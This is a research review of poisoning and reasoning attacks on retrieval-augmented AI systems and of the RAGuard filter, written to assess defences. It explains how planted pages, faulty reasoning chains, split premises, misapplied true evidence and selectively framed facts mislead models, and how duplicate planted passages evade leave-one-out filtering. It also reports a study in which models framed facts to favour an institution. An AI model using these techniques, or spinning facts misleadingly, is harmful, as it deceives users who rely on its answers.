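# Human Review and Active Learning for Detecting Reasoning Attacks on Retrieval-Augmented Systems

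## Retrieval-augmented systems, poisoned documents and the proposal for human review

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection as well as what it learned in training. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020. It lets a model draw on recent, specialised or private material, and AI search services use it to write answers with citations, where older search engines return a list of links.

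The method also lets anyone who can add documents to the collection influence the answers. Security researchers call planting documents for this purpose corpus poisoning. Many poisoned documents state a falsehood. Others, called reasoning attacks, mislead the model through the inferences it draws, so checking each stated fact may find little wrong. One suggestion for catching these attacks is to have people review suspicious cases, or to have an algorithm choose which cases people label and then train a classifier on those labels.

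### From the collection to the answer

A RAG system indexes its documents before anyone asks it a question. It first cuts them into chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk can obscure its central point and a short one can lose the context needed to understand it. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores these vectors in an index.

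The retriever also turns each question into a vector and looks for the chunks with the nearest vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which reaches 1 when they point the same way. A second model, the reranker, compares the shortlisted chunks with the question more closely, and the system keeps the best *k*, where *k* may be as small as five. The language model, called the generator, receives the question and these *k* chunks in a single prompt and writes the answer.

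No step in this basic design checks whether a passage is true. To succeed, according to Mu and colleagues, a planted passage must be close enough to the question to enter the top *k*, and must then mislead the model strongly enough to override what it learned in training.

Histories of poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented systems usually start with PoisonedRAG. Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia used this attack to show that a few planted texts could make a system give an attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran two versions of the attack on five standard question sets, and it succeeded on 62–91% of the targeted questions. When they added many more passages containing the correct answer to the collections, success fell to 3–21%.

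### Who can plant a document

Research on RAG poisoning mostly assumes that attackers can add documents to the collection a system searches. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes this assumption as often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections. A company that answers questions from its own manuals, for example, controls who can add to them. The assumption is more realistic for wikis, forums and the open web.

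Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how easily outsiders can get content cited by live AI search services. They recorded the sources cited by ten platforms, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and DeepSeek, and then tried to open accounts and post on 22 of the cited sites. On 15 of the 22, the barriers to both steps were low or medium. They then published articles about an invented concept, using distinctive phrases so that they could trace any later appearance. Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles within seven days.

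Citing a planted article is a weaker effect than changing the answer, though. Over the full week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of the inserted phrases. The effect seems to have depended heavily on how much other material about the topic was on the web. From the day a platform first cited an article, the phrases appeared in 32.2% of answers about the invented concept, but in 3.5% of answers on an already widely discussed matter of opinion. This fits the benchmark result for PoisonedRAG that planted text works best when it has little competing text.

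Liu and colleagues also found that the service is for sale. A marketing vendor placed 13 posts about an invented research topic for $14, and within an hour one platform had cited the vendor's material and repeated phrases inserted in it. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often the service works.

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain got a similar result with one web page. Early in 2026, Germain published an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first and cited a championship that did not exist. Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, which ran in the Namibian Sun, that Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, as did ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude did not. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist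 who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described acting on a tip that people were doing this all over the internet.

Research agents, which search the web many times before writing a long report, also draw on editable pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran three open-source agents on 176 questions and found that 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved came from platforms for user-generated content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The researchers then simulated an attack by altering a page's text before it reached the agent, so that nothing false went online. Adding about thirteen words to one page put a fictitious product or business into 22–37% of the reports, depending on the agent. Among reports for which the search had returned the altered page, the range was 38–51%. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements acknowledged that people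 were already attempting such attacks.

In each of these cases, the planted text stated its claim outright. The cases show that outsiders can plant text in the material AI systems use to answer questions, but they are not evidence that anyone has used a reasoning attack outside a laboratory.

### Counting attacks and detections

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted queries on which an attack achieves its aim. Studies define that aim differently, so their rates are hard to compare. Zhang, Xin and colleagues count a success when the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes human review, counts a success when a poisoned passage ranks above the correct one and also misleads the model. It calculates the rate only over queries for which the search returned a poisoned passage.

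Under that definition, a system can have a low attack success rate (ASR) without being well defended or useful. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, with a tenth of the material poisoned, an ordinary keyword search with no defence had an ASR of 0.000, because the poisoned rewrites kept most of the original keywords and so hardly changed the ranking. But the same search placed the correct passage among its first five results for only 7% of questions, which is too few for practical use.

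Evaluating a filter requires further measures because it can both miss poisoned passages and flag clean ones. Kumar and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell correct passages from poisoned rewrites of them, using Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with known answers. The middle column of the table gives the counts implied by the classifier's scores at 10% poisoning, scaled to 1,000 passages of each kind. The right-hand column gives the counts for 10,000 passages at the same catch and false-alarm rates, assuming that 1% are poisoned, a figure chosen only for illustration.

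| | Equal numbers | One poisoned in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clean passages | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Poisoned passages flagged | 228 | 23 |
| Clean passages flagged | 42 | 416 |
| Base rate: poisoned ÷ all passages | 50% | 1% |
| Catch rate: poisoned flagged ÷ all poisoned | 23% | 23% |
| False-alarm rate: clean flagged ÷ all clean | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Precision: poisoned flagged ÷ all flagged | 84% | 5% |
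| F1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Many papers call the catch rate recall. F1 combines recall and precision into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but its precision falls from 84% to 5% because clean passages outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1 in the second. At that ratio, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. A person reviewing the second queue would read about 19 clean passages for every poisoned one, and 77 of the 100 poisoned passages would never enter the queue. Precision measured on a heavily poisoned test set is therefore a poor guide to the workload in a collection where poison is rare.

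A measured success rate of zero also calls for some caution. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each query, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

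RAGuard's main result is a zero of this kind. Its filter, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), regenerates the answer with each retrieved passage left out in turn to measure how much that passage mattered. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.000 in every defended run on Natural Questions. The runs had 69 attackable queries when 10% of the material was poisoned and 190 when 30% was, so the upper bounds on the true rate are about 4.3% and 1.6%. Without the filter, the standard retriever had rates of 10.1% (seven of 69) and 5.3% (ten of 190). The filter therefore very probably helped against these attacks, but the zero is compatible with a few successes in every hundred attempts.

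The bound is looser for reasoning attacks. Kumar and colleagues divided their poisoned passages evenly among fabricated facts, contradictions and misleading reasoning. If the attackable queries followed the same split, only about 23 of the 69 tested a reasoning attack, and the upper bound rises to 13%. The rule also does not cover an attacker who changes method. Kumar and colleagues name coordinated passages that support the same false claim as their filter's central known weakness, and they had not yet measured how well the filter performs against such passages.

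### The proposal and what it takes for granted

RAGuard's first listed proposal for future work is to pair the ZKIP filter with either active learning or human verification to catch reasoning attacks that are too subtle for the filter alone. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which cases people label next to train a classifier. In human verification, a person decides whether a suspicious passage or answer should stand. Verification uses the reviewer's time on the case at hand, whereas a label collected through active learning may improve the classifier's decisions on many later cases.

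Kumar and colleagues mention the idea in one line, without specifying who the reviewers would be, what they would see or how many cases they would handle. No published study appears to have tested the combination, so any estimate of its value has to come from studies of its parts.

The proposal assumes that automatic filters miss enough attacks to make human review worthwhile, and there is good support for this. Among the seven defences that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested, those that try to detect poisoned text had a negligible effect on most attacks. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a test of defences against web pages written to distort AI answers, likewise found existing safeguards largely ineffective. But it also found that a lightweight baseline defence substantially reduced the success of misinformation with little loss of usefulness. Reviewers would not need to look for the attacks that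 such a defence stops.

A filter must also help reviewers find the attacks it fails to stop. It gives each passage or answer a suspicion score, which determines what the reviewers see. Some scores are misleading. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried a standard check that looks for text that is hard to predict with a language model, but their planted snippets were more predictable than ordinary forum posts, so a queue sorted by that score would have put the genuine posts at the top.

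For human review to work, reviewers have to recognise a reasoning attack even though each sentence in it may be true and they may not know the right answer themselves. Active learning, unlike plain verification, also requires that a modest number of well-chosen labels improve a classifier appreciably. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report that no labelled set of poisoned and ordinary posts exists to train a classifier for user-generated content, and they expect any such classifier to lag behind attackers as techniques change.

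Even if all of this holds, the gain has to justify the extra computation and reviewing time. ZKIP already needs six runs of the language model per question when *k* is five. If one passage in a hundred were poisoned, reviewers working with the text classifier in the table would read 439 passages to find at most 23 poisoned ones, and fewer if they made mistakes.

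## What makes an attack one on reasoning rather than on facts

What a reviewer has to look for, and where, depends on how the planted text misleads.

An attack is on reasoning rather than on facts if every sentence in the retrieved passages could pass a fact-check on its own and the passages could still lead the model to a wrong answer. The checker marks each sentence true or false without seeing the question or the other sentences. An attack that this check would expose is an attack on facts.

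Some attacks contain a false sentence but mislead the model largely through an argument or a combination of passages. Researchers describe these as attacks on reasoning too. The table applies the test to five cases.

| Case | Must it contain a false sentence? | What a sentence-by-sentence check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Plain false fact | Yes, the answer itself | The false answer |
| Faulty chain of reasoning | Yes, at least the conclusion | The false conclusion, but not necessarily the faulty step |
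| Split inference | Yes, at least one premise | A false sentence that may not mention the answer |
| Misapplied evidence | No | Nothing |
| True facts selected or framed to mislead | No | Nothing |

The right-hand column is based on a checker who always knows whether a sentence is true, but real checkers sometimes don't. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes 4,800 test cases that use fabricated evidence designed to be hard to disprove. The evidence raised models' belief scores for false claims by 93.0% on average, and ordinary fact-checking often failed against it. These cases are still attacks on facts, because a better-informed checker would find the false sentence.

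Checkers can also fail to recognize true statements. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models true statements based on Wikipedia and asked whether each was true, false or uncertain. On average, the models marked only 34–50% of them as true, depending on the language and the type of statement. The models had to answer from memory, so a checker with access to sources would probably do better.

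### Attacks that contain a false statement

Thomas Germain's web page about hot-dog-eating journalists is an example of an attack on facts, since checking its sentence about the championship would have exposed the false claim.

A faulty chain of reasoning gives steps that lead to a conclusion. For example, a passage might report that a town banned cars from its centre in March and that shop sales fell in April, then conclude that the ban caused the fall. Both reports may be true, but the conclusion is false if sales fell for some other reason. If the passage gave only the two reports, it would contain no false sentence and would be a case of true facts selected to mislead.

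A checker can expose a faulty chain of reasoning without examining the reasoning, by finding that its conclusion is false. When no source settles whether the conclusion is true, the checker can catch the fault only by noticing that the conclusion does not follow.

*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this kind on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with one planted document per question. Qwen3 and GLM4.5, two models that can reason step by step before answering, gave the attacker's chosen answer on 52–80% of the questions.

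It is less clear how much of this success came from the reasoning and how much from the false answer at the end of it. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), written by much the same team a year earlier, compared the two. Planted reasoning succeeded on 61% of 100 questions against a small reasoning model and on 56% against an ordinary model of the same size. Documents that only supplied wrong information succeeded on 51% and 58%, respectively. With 100 questions, each rate is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the results are only weak evidence that planted reasoning helps against reasoning models.

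In split inference, a false conclusion follows only when the model combines two or more passages. At least one of those passages must contain a false statement, because a valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. For example, anyone who reads in one passage that a shop closes on public holidays, and in another that Monday is a public holiday, will conclude that the shop is closed on Monday. If the shop is open that day, at least one of the two statements is false.

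The false statement may still be hard to find, because it need not mention the answer or even the subject of the question, and a checker with limited time would probably start with the sentences that do. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a split-inference attack on models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found that the larger models were more vulnerable.

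The 2025 chain-of-thought attack showed the opposite pattern, becoming less successful as models grew from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because a more capable model should be better at spotting a bad argument and at completing a good one. If one of the premises is false, completing the argument correctly still produces a wrong answer.

### True passages that answer a different question

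Misapplied evidence is a true passage that answers one question but that the model uses to answer a closely related one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition, which treats a passage as a claim with two parts: a scope, meaning the entity, time and place it concerns, and a value. A claim that the value at scope *s* is *x* is true if *x* = *v*(*s*), where *v*(*s*) is the correct value at *s*, and it applies to a question only if the question is also about *s*. A passage must be both true and applicable to support the right answer.

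*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024.

| Passage | Claim | True? | Applies to the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 123 joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Misapplied | 108 joined in 2023 | Yes | No |
| False | 108 joined in 2024 | No | Yes |

A sentence-by-sentence check can fill in the "True?" column but not the last one, because the checker isn't given the question. The check catches the false passage but misses the misapplied one, although both lead to the answer 108.

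In another of the paper's examples, the question is which film officially won Best Picture. The model finds a passage that correctly names the film first announced as the winner, and answers with that film.

To measure how often this happens, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested three models as search agents, which search and read repeatedly before they answer. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each agent answered every question three times with ordinary search results and three times with ten extra records that could appear among those results. The records were written to be true but answered a neighbouring question. The table's last column gives the share of answers in which the agent adopted the neighbouring question's answer.

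| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy without extra records | Accuracy with them | Change in points (95% interval) | Neighbouring answer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | xbench | 69.3% | 52.0% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −10.7) | 27.0% |
| | GAIA | 66.0% | 57.3% | −8.7 (−16.3 to −1.0) | 17.7% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 27.0% | 19.3% | −7.7 (−14.7 to −0.7) | 36.3% |
| | HLE | 28.7% | 26.7% | −2.0 (−9.0 to +5.0) | 17.7% |
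| GPT-5 mini | xbench | 65.0% | 52.7% | −12.3 (−19.0 to −5.7) | 23.0% |
| | GAIA | 59.0% | 53.3% | −5.7 (−14.0 to +2.7) | 22.0% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 31.7% | 22.0% | −9.7 (−18.0 to −1.7) | 29.0% |
| | HLE | 30.7% | 24.3% | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.3) | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | xbench | 74.3% | 71.0% | −3.3 (−9.0 to +2.0) | 7.7% |
| | GAIA | 62.3% | 57.0% | −5.3 (−11.7 to +1.0) | 10.7% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 43.0% | 52.3% | +9.3 (+1.7 to +17.0) | 5.0% |
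| | HLE | 46.7% | 44.7% | −2.0 (−8.0 to +4.3) | 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across the 12 pairs of agent and benchmark, and by 17.3 points at most. In six of the pairs, the 95% interval for the change lies entirely below zero. The drop averaged 8.9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch and 8.5 for GPT-5 mini, but only 0.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. One reason may be how the agents browse. In a sample of 100 runs per agent on xbench, the extra records appeared in the search results every time, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in only two.

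The adoption rates are mostly higher than the drops in accuracy because agents also adopted neighbouring answers on questions they would have got wrong anyway. For Tongyi on xbench, these questions account for nearly half of the adoptions.

A record could also do harm without supplying the final answer. In one case, the question asked for a chemical's identifier in a database, and the extra records gave a molecular weight. Tongyi identified the number as a molecular weight, searched for a compound that had it and returned that compound's identifier, which was also wrong. Checking the output only for the attacker's answer would have missed this error.

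The extra records can also help an agent. Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with them. One question asked for the main character of a video game that Gemini had not identified in its ordinary run. A record gave the game's title, and Gemini worked out the character from it. The same evidence can help one agent and mislead another. When asked how many albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, GPT-5 mini was misled by records covering 2001 to 2009 and answered two. Tongyi noticed the different dates, checked the list of albums and correctly answered three.

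Zhang, Huang and colleagues simulated the search results and published none of the records, so the study does not show how easily an attacker could get such pages into a real search index. Some of the records may also have been false. Three people audited 40 of the neighbouring questions and confirmed the supplied answer for 34. All 40 answers were wrong for the original question, so adopting any of them was an error, but up to 15% of the errors may have come from false evidence.

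Wang and colleagues compared misapplied evidence with false evidence for the same wrong answer. They tested six open-weight models of modest size on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly without help. A true passage with the wrong scope, given alone, made the models switch to the wrong answer on 29.3% of questions. The matching false passage did so on 75.4%. One model, OLMo-2-13B, was far more susceptible to the true passages than the others, and excluding it lowers the 29.3% to about 21%.

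Adding the correct passage almost removed the effect of misapplied evidence, which then misled the models on 0.9% of questions, but false evidence still misled them on 21.0%. A misapplied passage is true and does not contradict the correct one, so a model that sees both only has to pick the one that fits the question.

This makes the drops in *Lazy Grounding* look surprising, because its agents still received ordinary search results. A likely explanation is that its questions were harder. When an agent has to combine the results of several searches, there may be no single passage that states the answer, so a record with a ready-made answer to a similar question has little competition. If so, misapplied evidence is a greater danger to research agents than to systems that look up simple facts.

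The models could also be misled by passages they had recognized as out of scope. When Wang and colleagues asked separately whether each out-of-scope passage applied to the question, the models correctly rejected 62.4% of them, although every passage stated its scope explicitly. When given only a passage it had rejected, a model still chose the matching wrong answer on 20.3% of questions.

Shafiei and colleagues found a larger effect with questions about Iran in Farsi and English. One question was which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the accompanying hint truthfully described his later marriage to a German student. Such hints cut average accuracy across nine models from about 48% to 25% in Farsi and 23% in English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each received only the hint as context, so these figures are weak evidence of how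 a current model would do with several retrieved passages.

### True facts arranged to mislead

Evidence can concern exactly the right subject, contain no false statement and still mislead through what it includes or how it presents it. *Lying with Truths* (2026) defines one form of this with a graph. The points of the graph, *V*, are events or facts, and the links between them, *E*<sub>real</sub>, are the causal connections that really exist. A false narrative keeps the same points but adds a set of links, *E*<sub>false</sub>, that do not exist:

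*Ĝ* = (*V*, *E*<sub>real</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>false</sub>), where *E*<sub>false</sub> is not empty.

Checking a text sentence by sentence reveals no errors in its individual points. The fault is in the links added between those points, which the reader infers when no sentence states them.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. They showed the models social media posts that suggested each rumour without presenting it as an established fact. The system that produced the posts checked them against source records. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

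In one case, some posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and others reported the officer's death. The model concluded that the officer was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. In another, a model read a count of 13 people as 13 hostages. The added link concerned time in the first case and identity in the second, so the graph definition needs to cover more than causes.

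The arrangement of the facts made a large difference to whether the attack was accepted. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full version was accepted in 77.0% of cases and a much simpler version in 26.8%. Asking more models did not solve the problem, as acceptance stayed above 50% both when five copies of a model voted and when a further model reviewed their reports alongside the posts.

Acceptance here means that a model endorsed a claim the posts did not establish, which is a less serious failure than endorsing a false one. Some errors were also small, but the headline rate counts them the same as larger ones, such as an invented order of deaths. In an example about a shooting in Ottawa, the posts mentioned reports of the suspect's religious conversion, and the model accepted the conversion as fact.

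Hu and colleagues also found that a passage's influence does not show whether it misleads. They identified the posts that most raised a model's belief in a claim, then repeated the analysis in artificial worlds where they knew which claims followed from which. Similar patterns appeared when the evidence supported the claim, so a passage may change an answer a great deal because it is good evidence.

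Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering". In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) drew on paltering research by Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) to study how language models themselves present facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must make a decision, such as choosing an insurance plan, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts. Twelve models, or versions of models, summarised each scenario's six facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment.

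The goal hardly changed which facts the models included, with coverage of the unfavourable facts falling only from 99.6% to 98.5%. The order and wording changed more. Each scenario has nine pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, and the goal led models to put the favourable fact first in roughly one more of them. All 12 models also described the facts in terms that favoured the institution. For example, a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

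People noticed the difference when it was large. Two readers checked 50 pairs of summaries against the full list of facts and judged which summary, if either, gave a better impression than the facts warranted. They picked the goal-driven summary in 56% of judgements on the highest-scoring pairs and 14% on the lowest-scoring ones.

*JANUS* shows that looking for missing facts would not be enough to catch misleading pages, because a page could include every relevant fact, state each one accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. However, *JANUS* measures how models write, and it did not test whether such pages change a retrieval system's answers.

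### When a distracting page is an attack

A page reporting that 108 academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2023 is true, and useful to anyone who wants the figure for 2023. The same text would be part of an attack only if somebody had added it to spoil answers about 2024.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe two hypothetical ways someone might exploit this. A seller whose products fail one of shoppers' requirements could publish pages that closely match what those shoppers ask an AI system to recommend. These pages would be hard to tell apart from ordinary marketing. An AI developer could publish accurate pages that closely match the questions in a public benchmark, to lower competitors' scores.

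Even a false page may have been written without intent to deceive. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, in *Can Factual Statements Be Deceptive?*, point out that someone who argues that the Earth is flat and sincerely believes it does not intend to deceive. They treat a statement's truth, the author's belief in it and the author's intent as separate. A reviewer who sees only the text can check whether the statement is true but has to guess what the author believed and intended.

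Whether the author's intent matters depends on what the reviewer has to decide. It is irrelevant to whether a passage should count towards a particular answer. For example, a 2023 figure does not answer a question about 2024, no matter who published it or why. For this decision, the reviewer only needs to compare the passage with the question.

Intent matters more when deciding whether to delete a page or block its author. Deleting the 2023 page would remove the correct answer to another question, and the rise in Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ shows that a page about a neighbouring question can also provide a useful clue. Deletion makes sense if the page is one of many that an attacker has planted, since the attacker's other pages are then suspect too. The evidence of planting is mostly outside the text, in who posted the page, when they posted it, and whether many similar pages appeared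 together.

A single label of "poisoned" or "clean" therefore does not suit every case. A false fact is false whatever the question, so the label can apply to the passage alone. Misapplied evidence is a mismatch between a passage and a question, so the same passage would need opposite labels for different questions. In split inference and in misleading arrangements of true facts, the fault may appear only when someone reads several passages together. Reviewers who label passages one at a time, without the question, would produce wrong or meaningless labels for these attacks.

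Ordinary collections also contain many true pages about other years, other places, and other people with the same name. Wang and colleagues found that such pages can mislead models without any attacker. A reviewer looking for misapplied evidence should therefore expect that most of the pages they find are not part of an attack, even when those pages have caused a wrong answer.

### Questions with no single correct answer

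The studies of planted passages described so far mostly measure success against a known answer. Opinion manipulation, in which attackers plant text to change the view a system expresses on a disputed matter, has no such answer. Shafiei and colleagues excluded opinion questions. For example, they would keep a question about the average age of smokers in Iran, but removed one about whether smoking is acceptable.

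Researchers have studied opinion manipulation as a separate kind of attack, as in a 2025 paper on FlipedRAG. The success of such an attack must be measured by something like a shift in the system's position or in the balance of arguments it presents, so these success rates are not comparable with the share of questions a model gets wrong.

A reviewer can still test any factual claims in the planted text sentence by sentence, but cannot compare the final answer with the right one. A change of view alone is not evidence of manipulation, because good arguments also change views. *JANUS*, by Giannouris and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It allows a summary to recommend a course of action without counting as distorted, provided the summary presents the evidence fairly. Readers judged separately which summary was more likely to make someone act. Among the lowest-scoring pairs, they chose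 the goal-driven summary in 50% of judgements, although they found it misleading in only 14%.

Those readers could tell persuasion from distortion because they could compare the summaries with all six facts. In a real controversy, nobody can give a reviewer the complete evidence, and people disagree about which facts are relevant. Reviewers' own opinions would probably affect which omissions they noticed.

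There is also little evidence of how well planted text works on such questions. Liu, Hong and colleagues included a matter of opinion in their test of AI search services, but they counted repeated phrases. An answer could repeat a phrase without adopting its view, or adopt the view in other words.

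## How automatic filters score suspicious passages, and what they miss

Reviewers can read only a small share of what a busy system retrieves, so they depend on a filter's suspicion scores to select the right cases for review. If the filter gives reasoning attacks low scores, the reviewers never see them.

### How ZKIP scores a passage

ZKIP, the filter in RAGuard, is a leave-one-out test. For a question with *k* retrieved passages, it removes each passage in turn and measures how the system's answer changes.

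1. The language model answers the question using all *k* passages.
2. It answers *k* more times, each time without a different passage.
3. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors. The stability *s<sub>i</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage *i*, so a low value means that removing the passage changed the answer a lot.
4. The filter estimates the entropy *H* of each answer, which is meant to be high when the model is unsure. The entropy change Δ*H<sub>i</sub>* is the entropy with all passages minus the entropy without passage *i*. It is positive if the model becomes more certain once the passage is gone.
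5. The filter combines the two into a suspicion score, with λ = 0.5:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) + λ · max(0, Δ*H<sub>i</sub>*)

6. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers from the rest.

Here is an example with three passages and invented values.

| Passage removed | *s* | Δ*H* | 1 − *s* | 0.5 · max(0, Δ*H*) | Score *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
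| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Removing passage 2 changes the answer and makes the model more certain, so the filter discards it.

Removing a correct passage can change the answer as much as removing a poisoned one, so the stability term alone does not show which kind the filter has found. Kumar and colleagues expect the entropy term to help distinguish them, because removing a poisoned passage should leave the model less uncertain. But the entropy term has less weight than the stability term. A correct passage with a stability of 0.30 scores at least 0.70 regardless of the entropy change, and a poisoned passage with a stability of 0.50 would need an entropy change of more than 0.40 to outscore it.

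The entropy estimate also looks doubtful. True entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, which nobody can list. Kumar and colleagues instead take the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in the single answer it wrote, normalise them and calculate their entropy. If normalising means making the token probabilities sum to one, as the description suggests, the estimate can fall when the model becomes less sure. Four tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give an entropy of 1.39, but lowering one to 0.20 gives 1.26. The estimate also depends on the answer's length, since eight equally probable tokens give 2.08. Removing a passage could therefore raise that passage's score just by making the answer shorter.

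Scoring takes *k* + 1 runs of the model per question, which is 6 when *k* is 5 and 11 when *k* is 10. Generating the leave-one-out answers in parallel cuts the wait to about two rounds, but the amount of computation stays the same. Kumar and colleagues also suggest testing only a random half of the passages, but they did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy. With five passages, testing three would skip a single poisoned one 40% of the time.

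### What the ZKIP experiments measured

RAGuard has another layer besides ZKIP. Kumar and colleagues trained a second version of the retriever on poisoned rewrites of correct passages so that it would rank the rewrites lower. The table shows the number of successful attacks on Natural Questions with each retriever, calculated from the published rates.

| Share poisoned | Attackable queries | Successes, standard retriever | Successes, retriever trained on poison | Successes with ZKIP, either retriever |
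|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 | No run |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 | No run |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

Training the retriever made no consistent difference, but ZKIP stopped all 35 attacks that had succeeded at 10% and 30% poisoning. Some of the 35 probably involved the same questions. With ZKIP, no attacks succeeded in 69 queries at 10% poisoning, but the true success rate could still be about 4%.

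All of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Kumar and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed. They also used fairly weak attacks. They asked a language model to rewrite correct passages, whereas PoisonedRAG and similar attacks use text designed to rank highly and produce a chosen answer. Kumar and colleagues list a test against PoisonedRAG among their top priorities for further work.

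Kumar and colleagues report no separate result for misleading reasoning, which made up a third of the poisoned passages. They expect the entropy term to be the one that catches these passages. They planned to test this by running the filter with each term alone, but had not completed the runs.

Besides the success rate, a reviewer would want to know how often the highest-scoring passage was the poisoned one, how often ZKIP flagged clean passages, and how many final answers were correct. Kumar and colleagues do not report these figures. A filter could stop an attack by removing the poisoned passage and still leave the model with too little evidence to answer.

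Retrieval results provide some evidence that filtering harms clean passages. At 30% poisoning, with the retriever trained on poisoned data, the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4% after filtering, a relative drop of about one-seventh. The standard retriever's share did not change.

### Classifiers trained on labelled passages

ZKIP needs no labelled examples, but Kumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on passages labelled as poisoned or clean to see how well they could tell the two apart. One was the text classifier discussed earlier, which used only the text of the passages. Two others used eight measurements of each passage, including its rank in the search results and how much removing it changed the answer.

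The table includes the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. It suits a review queue because it measures the whole ordering. A random order has an expected AUPRC equal to the base rate, given in the last column. The base rates and some of the false-alarm rates are calculated from the other published figures.

| Classifier | Test passages | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | AUPRC | Random order |
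|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Natural Questions | 23% | 4% | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| Text only | Medical | 47% | 24% | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| Influence, simple (logistic regression) | Natural Questions | 61% | 46% | 0.377 | 0.375 |
| Influence, neural | Natural Questions | 79% | 42% | 0.732 | 0.375 |

The text classifier's low catch rate on Natural Questions hardly changed with the level of poisoning. Many of the rewrites differ from the original by only a few words, and the text alone doesn't show which version is true.

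The neural influence classifier did much better than a random order, which suggests that the effects of removing a passage contain useful information. The simple classifier's AUPRC was no better than chance, so that information must lie in combinations of measurements.

However, three of the eight measurements require the correct answer, which a working system does not have. One of them records whether removing the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, which nearly defines a successful attack. Kumar and colleagues report no result without these three measurements, so the 0.732 is an upper limit on what the classifier might achieve in use. Even at the published rates, if 1% of passages were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be poisoned.

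### Several copies of the same falsehood

A leave-one-out test fails when two planted passages make the same false claim. Removing either leaves the other in place, so the answer stays the same and both passages score close to zero.

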